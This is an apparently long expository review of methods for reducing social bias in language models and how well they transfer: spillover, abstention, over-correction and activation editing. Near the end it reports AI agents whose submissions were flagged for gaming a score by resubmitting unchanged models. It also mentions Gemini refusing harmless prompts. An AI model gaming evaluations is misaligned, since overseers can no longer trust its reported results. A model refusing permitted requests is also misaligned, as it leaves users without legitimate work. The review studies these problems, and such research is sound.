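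A direct test could start with a model that shows a racial gap in yes-or-no screening. Researchers would fine-tune one copy to reduce that gap and another on the same amount of unrelated hiring data, to separate the effect of the correction from that of extra training. Both copies and the original would then each act as a recruitment agent with working tools, handling pairs of applications that differ only in the name. The researchers would mainly measure the gap in who gets an interview and use it to calculate the transfer ratio. They would also record which files the agent opened, what it searched for and how many follow-up questions it asked, because any of these steps can put a candidate at a disadvantage.

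Complete runs wouldn't show where a gap arose, because once the agent does something different for one candidate, the two runs contain different information and later decisions can't be compared cleanly. Morla and colleagues define a replay method that holds everything constant at one step, changes only the sign of the person's group, and runs that step again. Comparing replayed steps with complete runs would show whether the correction failed at a particular step or small remaining gaps had accumulated. Search results need a separate check, since a web search for a name can return different material about different groups, and fine-tuning the model won't change that.

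The test would need many runs. If d is the share of pairs in which the two candidates get different outcomes, and n is the number of pairs before and after the correction, the standard error of the change in the gap is approximately

√(2d / n)

With d at 20 percent and 1,800 pairs, the standard error is 1.5 points, so a fall in the gap from 6 points to 3 would be only twice the standard error. Even this requires 7,200 complete runs for one model and one correction, each with many calls to the model. That may be one reason researchers still test agents with single decisions.

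## Effects on biases the correction did not target

A developer who repeats only the original audit can't detect spillover into other biases. Spillover can happen because a model has no separate compartment for each bias. Let u be the gradient of the targeted bias, which measures how that bias changes with each weight, and let v be the gradient of another bias. A small training step of size η against the targeted bias changes the weights by −ηu, which changes the two biases by about

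targeted bias: −η‖u‖²

other bias: −η(u·v)

If the gradients u and v both have length 1 and u·v is 0.3, the other bias falls by 0.3 points for every point the correction removes from the targeted bias. If u·v is −0.3, the other bias rises by the same amount. Whether it falls or rises depends on how the two biases overlap inside the model, which the developer usually doesn't know.

A correction can also damage the model's general language ability, which can move all its bias scores towards those that random answers would get. Or the model may learn to decline questions about any group, which can lower the scores without changing which group it would favour if it had to choose.

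### StereoSet's scores

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for effects on biases the correction did not target. They used the part of the StereoSet benchmark that gives a context sentence and three possible continuations. For example, "My neighbor is Hispanic" is followed by a stereotype (he doesn't speak English), an anti-stereotype (he is a teacher who went to college) and an unrelated statement (dogs have funny tails).

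The stereotype score (SS) is again the percentage of items in which the model prefers the stereotyped continuation, ideally 50. StereoSet's fluency measure is the language modelling score (LMS), the percentage in which at least one meaningful continuation beats the unrelated one, ideally 100. A third score, ICAT, combines them:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A fall in ICAT doesn't necessarily mean that bias has increased. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If a correction reduces bias by lowering the SS to 55 but also lowers the LMS to 75, the ICAT falls to 75 × 45/50 = 67.5. Starting from 72, a loss of 3.2 points could come from a rise in SS from 60 to 61.8 or from a fall in LMS from 90 to 86.

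### One target at a time

Chand and colleagues applied four correction techniques to each of ten open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Each run targeted one kind of bias (gender, profession, race or religion), for a total of 160 runs. They then measured every corrected model on all four kinds of bias. The table shows how often each technique lowered the stereotype score for the bias it targeted.

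| Technique | What it changes | Runs with a lower score on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Activations in the second-to-last layer | 35.0% |
| Activation patching | Activations in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt | Adds an instruction and examples | 45.0% |
| BiasEdit | Weights in the second-to-last layer | 72.5% |

The first two techniques subtract a bias direction from the activations. BiasEdit is the weight-editing method of Xu and colleagues.

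ICAT on the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6 percent of runs. It got significantly worse in 31.5 percent of the 480 measurements of untargeted biases. When profession was the target, average ICAT for profession fell by 3.16 points. When race was the target, average ICAT fell by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession.

Religion had both the largest beneficial and the largest harmful spillovers. Chand and colleagues attribute this to text from Western countries, which often discusses religion together with ethnicity, gender roles and particular jobs. They conclude that every correction involves trade-offs.

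### Weighing the "no free lunch" claim

The averages fit general damage to the models better than a trade of one bias for another. ICAT for profession fell by almost the same amount whether the technique targeted profession or race. If reducing racial bias had increased profession bias, one would expect a correction aimed at profession to do better on that measure. The LMS also fell in seven of the ten models, and generally fell more in the smaller ones.

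Three of the four techniques lowered the targeted score in fewer than half of their runs, so many of the side effects came from corrections that hadn't worked. Prompting was especially disadvantaged because seven of the models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. BiasEdit, the fourth technique, worked in most runs and produced the three largest beneficial spillovers. But in one of these, the LMS fell by more than 20 percent, so the lower stereotype score may reflect damage to the model. BiasEdit's results also varied far more between runs than those of the other techniques.

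The average losses are uncertain too. The 95 percent confidence interval for each of the two profession figures, calculated from the reported test statistics, runs from about −6.0 to −0.3. With 16 combinations of target and measured bias tested, one false positive at the 5 percent level would not be surprising. Each average also covers 40 runs on only ten models, so the runs are less independent than the test assumes. StereoSet had only 78 items for religion, so one changed preference moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 for race. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that small categories may exaggerate the spillovers.

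The comparison between 20.6 and 31.5 percent is also uneven, because one figure measures improvement in the targeted bias and the other measures worsening in untargeted biases. It therefore doesn't show whether untargeted biases worsened more often than they improved.

None of the four techniques was fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs, the models were small, and all the scores came from one benchmark based on sentence probabilities. The study is good reason for developers to measure untargeted biases after a correction, but it doesn't establish that reducing one bias usually makes another worse.

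### Beneficial spillover

Other experiments have found that a correction can help groups it never mentioned. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who defies a stereotype or taking that person's point of view. It turns each exercise into three written steps. In one training example, a company refuses to promote non-binary employees because it doubts their ability to lead. The target response names the stereotype, explains why it is unfair and concludes that leadership depends on skills and experience.

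The researchers fine-tuned models on 500 such examples plus 100 ordinary instructions. To test for spillover, they used examples that concerned only gender. Llama 3.1 8B then also showed less bias on other dimensions, with a largest reduction of 14.8 percent. The paper also gives this figure as percentage points, which would usually mean a much larger effect. If a bias score starts at 10, a 14.8 percent reduction lowers it by about 1.5 points.

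A procedure that never depends on gender could plausibly work for religion or age. But fine-tuning alone gave modest and inconsistent reductions in the main tests. The best configurations also instructed the model to revise its first answer to remove bias, and that instruction applies to any group. When a correction includes this step, some of the apparent spillover may come from the instruction rather than from what the model learned about gender. Raj and colleagues also caution that the model may only have become better at producing answers that score well on bias benchmarks.

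Their results support the idea that a correction can lower a model's bias scores by damaging its general abilities. Some rival methods, including BiasEdit, reached similarly low bias scores but did much worse on reasoning questions. The new method kept reasoning accuracy at about its original level, so general damage is unlikely to explain its gains.

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports a beneficial side effect in BERT and two smaller related models. Correcting gender and race bias also shifted their CrowS-Pairs scores for religion, nationality, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. BERT's overall score, which includes the targeted categories, fell from 60.48 to 51.86, close to the ideal of 50. TinyBERT's fell from 58.16 to 46.22, which is closer to 50 but means that the model now rated the less stereotypical sentence as more likely in over half of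 the pairs. The paper treats this as an improvement. A developer would still need the score for each category, because an overall score near 50 can result from a stereotype about one group and a reversed stereotype about another.

These positive results come from different methods and mostly different models, so they don't refute Chand and colleagues' findings. But they show that spillover isn't always harmful, which fits the parallel race and gender gaps in the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues.

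### Fairness by declining to answer

A model can also appear to improve across many groups because it tends to choose "unknown". *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 models, including base models and versions that companies had tuned to follow instructions. It used BBQ, which offers "unknown" as an answer, and UnQover, whose ambiguous questions have only two answers, each naming a person or group.

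On ambiguous BBQ questions, "unknown" is correct, and the bias score reduces to

s = (S − A) / N

where S is the number of stereotyped answers, A the number of answers against the stereotype, and N the number of questions. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model gives 50 stereotyped answers, 40 against the stereotype and 10 "unknown". Its score is 0.10. Tuning changes these to 5, 4 and 91. The score falls to 0.01, though the model still leans towards the stereotype in five of the nine cases where it commits itself, the same proportion as before.

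Abstaining can even raise the score. If tuning leaves 30 stereotyped answers, 10 against the stereotype and 60 "unknown", the score doubles to 0.20, because answers against the stereotype have fallen from 40 to 10 and stereotyped ones only from 50 to 30. Jeong and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives average scores on ambiguous questions, multiplied by 100. Positive values indicate stereotyping.

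| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.59 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.95 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.95 | 15.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.89 | 5.83 |

The researchers measured abstention directly by counting how many of a base model's biased answers changed to "unknown" after tuning. More than half did in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, but both still gave some stereotyped answers. On UnQover, where "unknown" wasn't an option, stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in the smaller models. GPT-4o mini often abstained on BBQ but leaned towards women on UnQover's gender questions. A few heavily safety-trained models declined to choose even on UnQover.

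A forced choice isn't always a better measure of fairness. A model should decline when a question can't be answered, and if it also declines in actual use, it won't act on its hidden preference. The preference matters when the user doesn't let the model decline, for example by demanding a shortlist of three from ten similar applicants. Abstaining is an error when the text contains the answer. On such BBQ questions, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 were about as inaccurate as GPT-2, and Jeong and colleagues describe both Gemini models as abstaining heavily.

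Their study concerns companies' general tuning rather than a correction for one bias, but it shows how a spillover test could mislead. If a correction for gender bias taught a model to answer "unknown" whenever a question mentioned a group, its BBQ bias scores for religion and nationality would fall too. An auditor would need the abstention rate and a forced-choice test to tell whether the model's preferences had changed.

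### Image generators and over-correction

A correction for under-representation can affect requests it wasn't meant for, as happened with two image generators. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to its image generator DALL·E 2 in *Reducing Bias and Improving Safety in DALL·E 2*. The change applied when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. *New Scientist* reported that month that the service was adding words such as "black" or "female" to some prompts. This kind of correction changes the prompt but does not change the image model's own associations.

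Google had a similar aim for its chatbot Gemini, but in February 2024 the chatbot produced images of what Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call "racially diverse Nazis". Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

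A varied set of people is a reasonable response to a request for football players, but not to a request for German soldiers in 1943. Both causes Google gave are side effects of corrections, one an over-correction and the other a tendency to refuse requests. But its account contains no measurements, so we can't tell from it how often either occurred or how much each contributed. We also can't predict from these cases what fine-tuning would do to a language model, because DALL·E 2's change was to the system around the model and Google didn't explain its tuning in detail.

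### Recognising differences that matter

Most bias tests can't detect this kind of over-correction, because they give a model a better score for treating groups identically. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were designed to favor identical treatment. They built eight new benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions where the groups should get different answers and 1,000 where they shouldn't.

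Four of the eight benchmarks test facts. For example, one question asks which applicants a synagogue may limit its search to when hiring an executive director. The correct answer is Reform Jews, and the wrong options include Presbyterians and "religion cannot be used". The other four benchmarks require value judgements, such as whether there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans into a particular occupation.

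Let A be the number of questions in the first group that the model answers correctly, and let F be the number in the second group where it wrongly favours one of the groups. The two measures are

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + F)

DiffAware is the share of relevant differences between groups that a model recognises. CtxtAware is the share of the model's distinctions between groups that are correct. Suppose a model distinguishes between groups in 600 of the 1,000 cases where it should, and in 200 cases where it shouldn't. Its DiffAware is 0.60 and its CtxtAware is 0.75. If a fairness instruction reduces the correct distinctions to 300 and the incorrect ones to 50, CtxtAware rises to 0.86, and an ordinary bias test would probably also show an improvement, but DiffAware falls by half, to 0.30.

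The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of an ideal 1 on BBQ and on Tamkin and colleagues' decision scenarios, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models tended to score higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

Four prompts meant to reduce bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every test on three of the larger models. The effect was greater for value judgements, but the prompts also affected factual answers. A model that had correctly stated that women were over-represented in an occupation could reverse its answer when told to be fair. The exception was a benchmark on asylum claims, perhaps because the prompts made models more likely to grant a claim to one group than to deny it to both. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so they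 also made models distinguish between groups where they should not have.

The results on factual questions are stronger evidence of over-correction than those on recruitment, because someone who opposes affirmative action would reject some of the "correct" recruitment answers. For that reason, Wang and colleagues advise against averaging across benchmarks. Four of the eight benchmarks also depend on conditions in the United States.

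Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four benchmarks of value judgements. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. To counter this, they used a two-step prompt in which the model first decides whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then uses that decision to answer the question. This prompt gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

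The first step often went wrong, though. The correct share of "different" decisions was 50 percent on every benchmark, but Llama 3 8B chose "different" at least 98.9 percent of the time on all four. GPT-5.6-Luna chose it 96.7 percent of the time for affirmative action and 10.6 percent for cultural appropriation. A model that nearly always chooses "different" can get a high DiffAware score without judging the situation well. On two benchmarks, replacing the model's decisions with the correct ones barely changed its final answers. Zhang and colleagues accept that the shortcut had partly moved to the first step. They also limited answers to a single token, roughly a word or less, so the results may understate what current models can do when they reason first.

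Both studies tested prompts, so the effect of fine-tuning on these scores remains uncertain. Counterfactual data augmentation could lower DiffAware scores too, since its paired examples train the model to ignore the group. A developer can check for this by adding to the re-audit some questions whose answers should depend on the group.

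## What changes inside the model

A model can pass a repeated audit for two different reasons. The correction may have removed the association between a group and a trait, or it may only have stopped that association from affecting answers in the audited context. A simplified formula shows why this matters for transfer. Let h be the model's internal activations for an application, and suppose a task turns them into a score

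score = w·h

where w sets how much each activation counts. If the activations for two otherwise identical applicants differ by δ, their scores differ by w·δ. A correction that shrinks δ to zero closes this gap for every task. A correction that changes w until w·δ = 0 closes it only for tasks that use the same w. A ranking or a Spanish prompt may use other weights, and the gap there may be as large as before. The repeated audit gives the same result in both cases, so some researchers have looked for the difference in the activations themselves.

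### Word embeddings after debiasing

The best-known early demonstration is *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which examined two corrections for gender bias in word embeddings. Both measured a word's bias by how far its vector extends along a gender direction, roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". One correction set this distance to zero for words that should be neutral. The other trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single number, which the developer could then drop.

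Both corrections succeeded by their own measure, but removing one direction barely changes how close words are to each other. If x and y are the vectors of two words and g has length 1, their similarity after the removal is

x′·y′ = x·y − (x·g)(y·g)

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and each has a projection of 0.3 towards the female side. Removing these projections lowers their similarity only to 0.51. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but is still close to other words people associate with women.

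Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. After the two corrections, the clusters still matched the words' original gender bias in 92.5 and 85.6 percent of cases, compared with almost 100 percent before. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the original gender bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy after one correction and 96.5 percent after the other.

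Some of the most biased words, such as "bra" and "breastfeeding", relate to gender through their meaning, so even a good correction would leave part of this pattern. The tests also show only that a classifier can recover the gender information, not that a later system will use it. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a résumé classifier could learn to use it from biased hiring data. Steed and colleagues' results with RoBERTa fit that concern, since their occupation classifier showed gender gaps even though they had removed gender directions beforehand.

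### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Fine-tuning might remove an association more thoroughly than subtracting one direction does. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested how fine-tuning affects abilities that a model already has, using small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They trained one model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

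After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which makes small changes to the weights, the model seemed to have lost its original ability to count a's. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored it, and a simple classifier could still predict the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues describe the change from fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around the old ability. A higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying computation too.

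The researchers found a similar pattern in models that had learned to write children's stories with plot twists and were then fine-tuned to avoid them. One version of this fine-tuning reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12 percent, the same as in a model that had never been trained on twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56 percent in the model that had previously learned twists and 31 percent in the other. After 300 steps, the shares were 69 and 44 percent.

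Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. The training loss is stronger evidence for the conclusion these percentages support, because the fine-tuned models relearned quickly and reached a lower loss than the comparison models ever did.

Counting letters and writing twists are skills, and a social bias may respond differently to fine-tuning. But if a bias correction works like a wrapper, a company that later fine-tunes the model for another purpose could undo the correction without noticing. Jain and colleagues warn of this risk for safety training in general.

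### Fair mortgage decisions with a race signal inside

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for a hidden association in current open models. They gave Gemma 3 12B, a Google model tuned to follow instructions, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27 percent of applications with White-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, and these favored each group about equally often.

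The activations still differed between the two groups. Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the difference over all pairs at each of the model's 48 layers. The length of this average difference grew from near zero to about 1,200 just before the final layer, where it fell to about 8. The activations as a whole grew too, so the difference was about 1 percent of their size both at layer 24, where it began to increase, and near its peak.

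To test whether this difference can affect decisions, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names. In layers 18 to 24, a multiplier of 40 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Adding or subtracting the difference for denied applicants rarely produced an approval. In Qwen2.5 14B, decisions on applicants with Black-associated names changed most easily, and in Llama 3.1 8B the method didn't reliably change decisions.

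The experiment shows that amplifying the race signal can change a decision, but an ordinary name never shifts the activations that much. At 40 times its normal length, the added vector is about 40 percent as long as the activations. As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann used vectors computed from differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. They were also shorter, so the same multiplier would have shifted the activations less. The test therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the vector's direction from the effect of its length.

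Tripathy and Buckmann also found that certain prompts and a small amount of adverse training could produce a racial gap. They conclude that developers' tuning suppresses racial associations without removing them. That may be right, but the study can't show that the model once used race in these decisions and then learned to ignore it. It has no usable measurement from before the tuning, because the base version of Gemma 3 approved every application. A difference in activations isn't a bias in itself, because a model needs to represent names to write a letter to the applicant.

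Models' answers provide indirect evidence of what changes inside them. Liu and colleagues infer that biases from initial training persist through fine-tuning, because BiasUnlearn's weight changes from base models also worked in instruction-tuned versions. This is plausible, since the changes would probably have had little effect if tuning had already removed the association. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compares explicit and implicit bias across seven types of task and nine kinds of bias, including caste. This comparison can show where a bias remains, but it can't locate the cause inside the model.

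### Finding and editing a bias direction

If the association remains in the activations, a developer can try to remove it there while the model is running. This requires a direction that represents the group. The usual method is to run the model on many texts about each of two groups and average the activations at a given layer. Let r₊ be the average for one group and r₋ the average for the other. The bias direction is their difference, scaled to length 1:

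u = (r₊ − r₋) / ‖r₊ − r₋‖

If the texts differ only in the group, other features such as work experience occur equally often on both sides and cancel out.

The simplest edit subtracts everything that lies along u, as SentDebias does, so the projection ⟨v,u⟩ of each activation v becomes zero. But zero may be far from the values that the model normally produces for either group. Affine concept editing uses the midpoint between the groups instead:

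b = ½(⟨r₊,u⟩ + ⟨r₋,u⟩)

v′ = v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u

Because u has length 1, the projection of v′ on u is always b, whatever it was before.

As a two-dimensional example, let u = (1, 0), and let the groups' average projections be 3 and 1, so the midpoint b is 2. An applicant with the activation (2.8, 0.5) has a projection of 2.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint. The edit subtracts 0.8 along u and gives (2, 0.5). It moves an applicant from the other group with the activation (1.2, 0.5) to the same point. Simply subtracting the whole projection would have moved both to (0, 0.5), well outside the usual range.

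The edit is limited because it doesn't change the second number. If the other applicant's activation had been (1.2, 0.1), the edit would give (2, 0.1), and the model could still distinguish the two applicants. Gonen and Goldberg found the same weakness in word embeddings. A language model has thousands of dimensions, and the group may affect many of them.

### An edit that carried over to résumés

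Karvonen and Marks applied affine editing to every token at every layer. They computed the directions for race and gender from short synthetic scenarios and tested the edit on real résumés, so the test context differed from the one used to build the correction.

They also adjusted the direction by dividing each component of r₊ − r₋ by that component's standard deviation before scaling the result to length 1. This prevents a few highly variable components from dominating, but u no longer points exactly along the difference between the groups, so the edit can leave part of that difference in place. They kept the adjustment because it reduced the damage to Gemma 3's general abilities. Simple subtraction had made some models unable to give valid answers.

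When the prompt included company details, the edit reduced the racial gap to below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. It also worked without names, when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college can also indicate prestige and region, but the edit used directions derived from names, so its success suggests the models were responding to race.

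The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points, so it didn't achieve equality by rejecting everyone.

This is some of the strongest evidence of transfer for any kind of correction, but the prompts still contained anti-bias instructions, so the results show the combined effect of the edit and the instructions. The main results also lack a comparison with edits along random directions, which would show how much of the improvement comes simply from disturbing the model.

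### A race subspace that depends on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit invented applicants to universities or hire them for jobs. Each profile appeared with names suggesting an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant. The bias score is

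bias score = 100 × average standard deviation of the four decisions on a profile

where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. It is 0 if the name never matters and 50 if the model accepts two of the four versions of every profile.

Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for a subspace, a set of many directions, instead of a single one. It takes the activations H(s) and H(t) of two applicants, s and t, and copies the part inside the candidate subspace from s to t:

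H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P·H(s)

P keeps the part of the activation inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. Training adjusts the subspace until the new decision matches the one the model would make for applicant t with applicant s's name. With the best subspace in Gemma, the two decisions matched in 85 percent of admissions cases. To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part inside the subspace with its average over applicants of all races, which lowered Gemma's bias score in admissions from 13.54 to 5.75.

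They then tested whether a subspace from one setting works in another. The table gives Gemma's bias scores and, for comparison, the effect of removing a random subspace. The last column gives the change in the overall acceptance rate after averaging, in percentage points.

| Subspace built on → tested on | Before | Race averaging | Random subspace removed | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
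| Admissions → hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | +4.3 |
| Hiring → admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 | 13.32 | +0.4 |
| Running text → bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | −37.2 |
| Bulleted list → running text | 10.94 | 6.44 | 11.99 | +2.1 |
| Race implied by name → race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | +20.5 |
| Race stated → race implied by name | 12.04 | 4.41 | 17.36 | +12.4 |

In the transfer from admissions to hiring, averaging closed 63 percent of the gap, but removing a random subspace also closed 46 percent. The acceptance rates move in steps of 0.25 points, which suggests 400 profiles per group. If so, the difference between the remaining gaps, 2.67 and 3.95, comes from about 10 to 12 profiles.

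Applying the correction from running text to a bulleted list shows why the acceptance rate matters. The bias score fell by two thirds, but only because Gemma rejected nearly everyone. The correction worked fairly well in the opposite direction, an asymmetry Nguyen and Tan describe as puzzling. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole layer's activations reduced bias almost as much as averaging the race subspace, so that result reveals little about race in particular.

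Llama 3.2 did worse. Its subspace built on admissions reduced the bias score there from 14.20 to 9.58, but made the model accept every job applicant. Even the subspace built on hiring increased the bias score in hiring, from 26.79 to 37.84. Nguyen and Tan conclude that models may represent race differently when the task changes even slightly.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two edits differ greatly in size. Nguyen and Tan changed 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072, while Karvonen and Marks changed two directions per layer. Replacing a quarter or a third of a model's dimensions can disrupt it, whatever those dimensions represent. Removing a random subspace made Gemma reject every applicant in the original admissions test. Some of the failures may therefore come from general damage, so they don't prove that the model represents race differently in each task.

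Where the edit is made may matter as much. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. The activations there also contain the model's leaning towards "yes" or "no". The search selects a subspace by how well it changes decisions, so the subspace can include parts of the decision along with race. Averaging those parts in a new prompt could push every applicant towards the same answer, as happened with the bulleted list. Karvonen and Marks's directions came from average differences between groups and didn't depend on any decision. Their edit also acted on the name and every later word.

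Model size is another possible cause. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion weights, which may represent race more consistently across tasks than the small models do. The small models were also very sensitive to wording. Llama 3.2 accepted nearly everyone when the profile was in running text, and fairness instructions made both models accept or reject almost all applicants in some tests. Karvonen and Marks kept such instructions in their prompts, and the instructions may have helped the edit.

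The measures also differ in strictness. Karvonen and Marks report the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, in which decisions that favour opposite groups cancel out, while the bias score counts all of them. An edit could therefore appear to remove all of the bias on one measure and only some of it on the other.

The size and place of the edit seem the most likely explanations, because they account for why models suddenly accepted or rejected everyone. But transfer was also poor when Nguyen and Tan swapped only the race part between applicants. On the bulleted list, swapping with the subspace from running text worked no better than swapping with a random subspace, so some of the difference between prompts may be real. Applying both edits to the same models, résumés and prompts, with random directions as a control, would separate these explanations. No published study seems to have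 done this.

### Switching off attention heads

Another kind of internal edit removes whole components. Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, worked with attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. They first added an invented country to the model's vocabulary and trained only its vector, using 500 short texts that expressed a stereotype such as "people from there are bad drivers". They then looked for the heads that contributed most to the stereotyped answer. For each head, the measure is

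Δ = contribution to the score of the stereotyped word − contribution to the score of the neutral word

They switched off the heads with the highest average Δ by multiplying their output by zero.

To test transfer, they switched off all the heads they had found for six stereotypes at once. The model then completed sentences about 45 other national stereotypes, such as that Italians are always gesticulating. Another language model rated each completion from 0 (no stereotype) to 3 (strong stereotype). The full method also includes an instruction to explain and avoid stereotypes, so the table shows results for the instruction alone for comparison.

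| Model | Original | Instruction alone | Instruction and heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The instruction accounts for most of the reduction in every model. Switching off the heads clearly helped in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, made little difference in Mistral and Llama 3.2, and didn't help in Gemma. The test set was not entirely new, because one of its prompts is "People from Germany drink a lot of" and heavy drinking was among the six stereotypes used to choose the heads. The edited model answered with a general statement about avoiding stereotypes, which earns a perfect score but may only be a refusal to answer. MMLU scores fell by up to about 8 points.

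Islam and colleagues suggest that different biases share parts of the model's internal space. By contrast, *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the connections behind gender bias and demographic bias hardly overlapped in GPT-2 and Llama 2. Editing those connections reduced bias but also harmed unrelated tasks, such as recognising names in a text. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied biases that cues in a prompt can trigger, and found that a direction computed for one bias partly corrected others, but each bias's own direction always worked best.

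These results are compatible if the overlap depends on how similar the biases are. All the stereotypes in *BiasGym* concerned nationality, so the shared heads may process statements about countries. Switching them off could reduce many national stereotypes without changing a gender gap in hiring.

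## Training against several tests at once

Training a correction against several unlike tasks makes it less likely that the association stays in the model and only stops affecting the audited task. In the simplified formula for a task's score, w·h, three tasks use different weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, but the activations h for two otherwise identical applicants differ by the same δ in each task. Training can close the three gaps by changing each set of weights until w₁·δ, w₂·δ and w₃·δ are zero, or by reducing δ itself to zero. Only reducing δ also closes the gap in a fourth task that nobody tested.

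Training isn't guaranteed to find the shared solution, but only the piecemeal one needs another adjustment for every task the developer adds. This reasoning fits Joshi and He's finding that new kinds of edit helped more than further examples of the same kind. Chen and colleagues have applied the principle to faults in chatbots, including social bias.

### An automated search for corrections

The study covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each fault, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching in parallel for training methods. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results. It then chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. After a monitoring model approved the code, the method was used to train a small open model for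 about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.

The agents knew the names of the three to five tests that counted towards the score, but never saw the questions. Another test was hidden from them. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most methods combined templates, public datasets and the target model's own output. A second monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, usually because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 was used as a reported result.

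The best methods also beat the human researchers' best ideas on all seven faults the humans worked on, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent of this kind, which reduced failures including sycophancy and political bias.

### How the score treats a neglected test

Chen and colleagues combine the shares of the gap closed on k tests with a geometric mean:

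C = (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k)^(1/k)

If a method leaves any test at or below its original score, C is zero. The hypothetical methods in this table all have the same ordinary average.

| Shares closed on three tests | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The score also gives an agent a strong reason to work on the weakest test. In the second row, raising the neglected share from 0.05 to 0.10 lifts C from 0.34 to 0.42, while raising the first share from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts C by less than 2 percent of its value.

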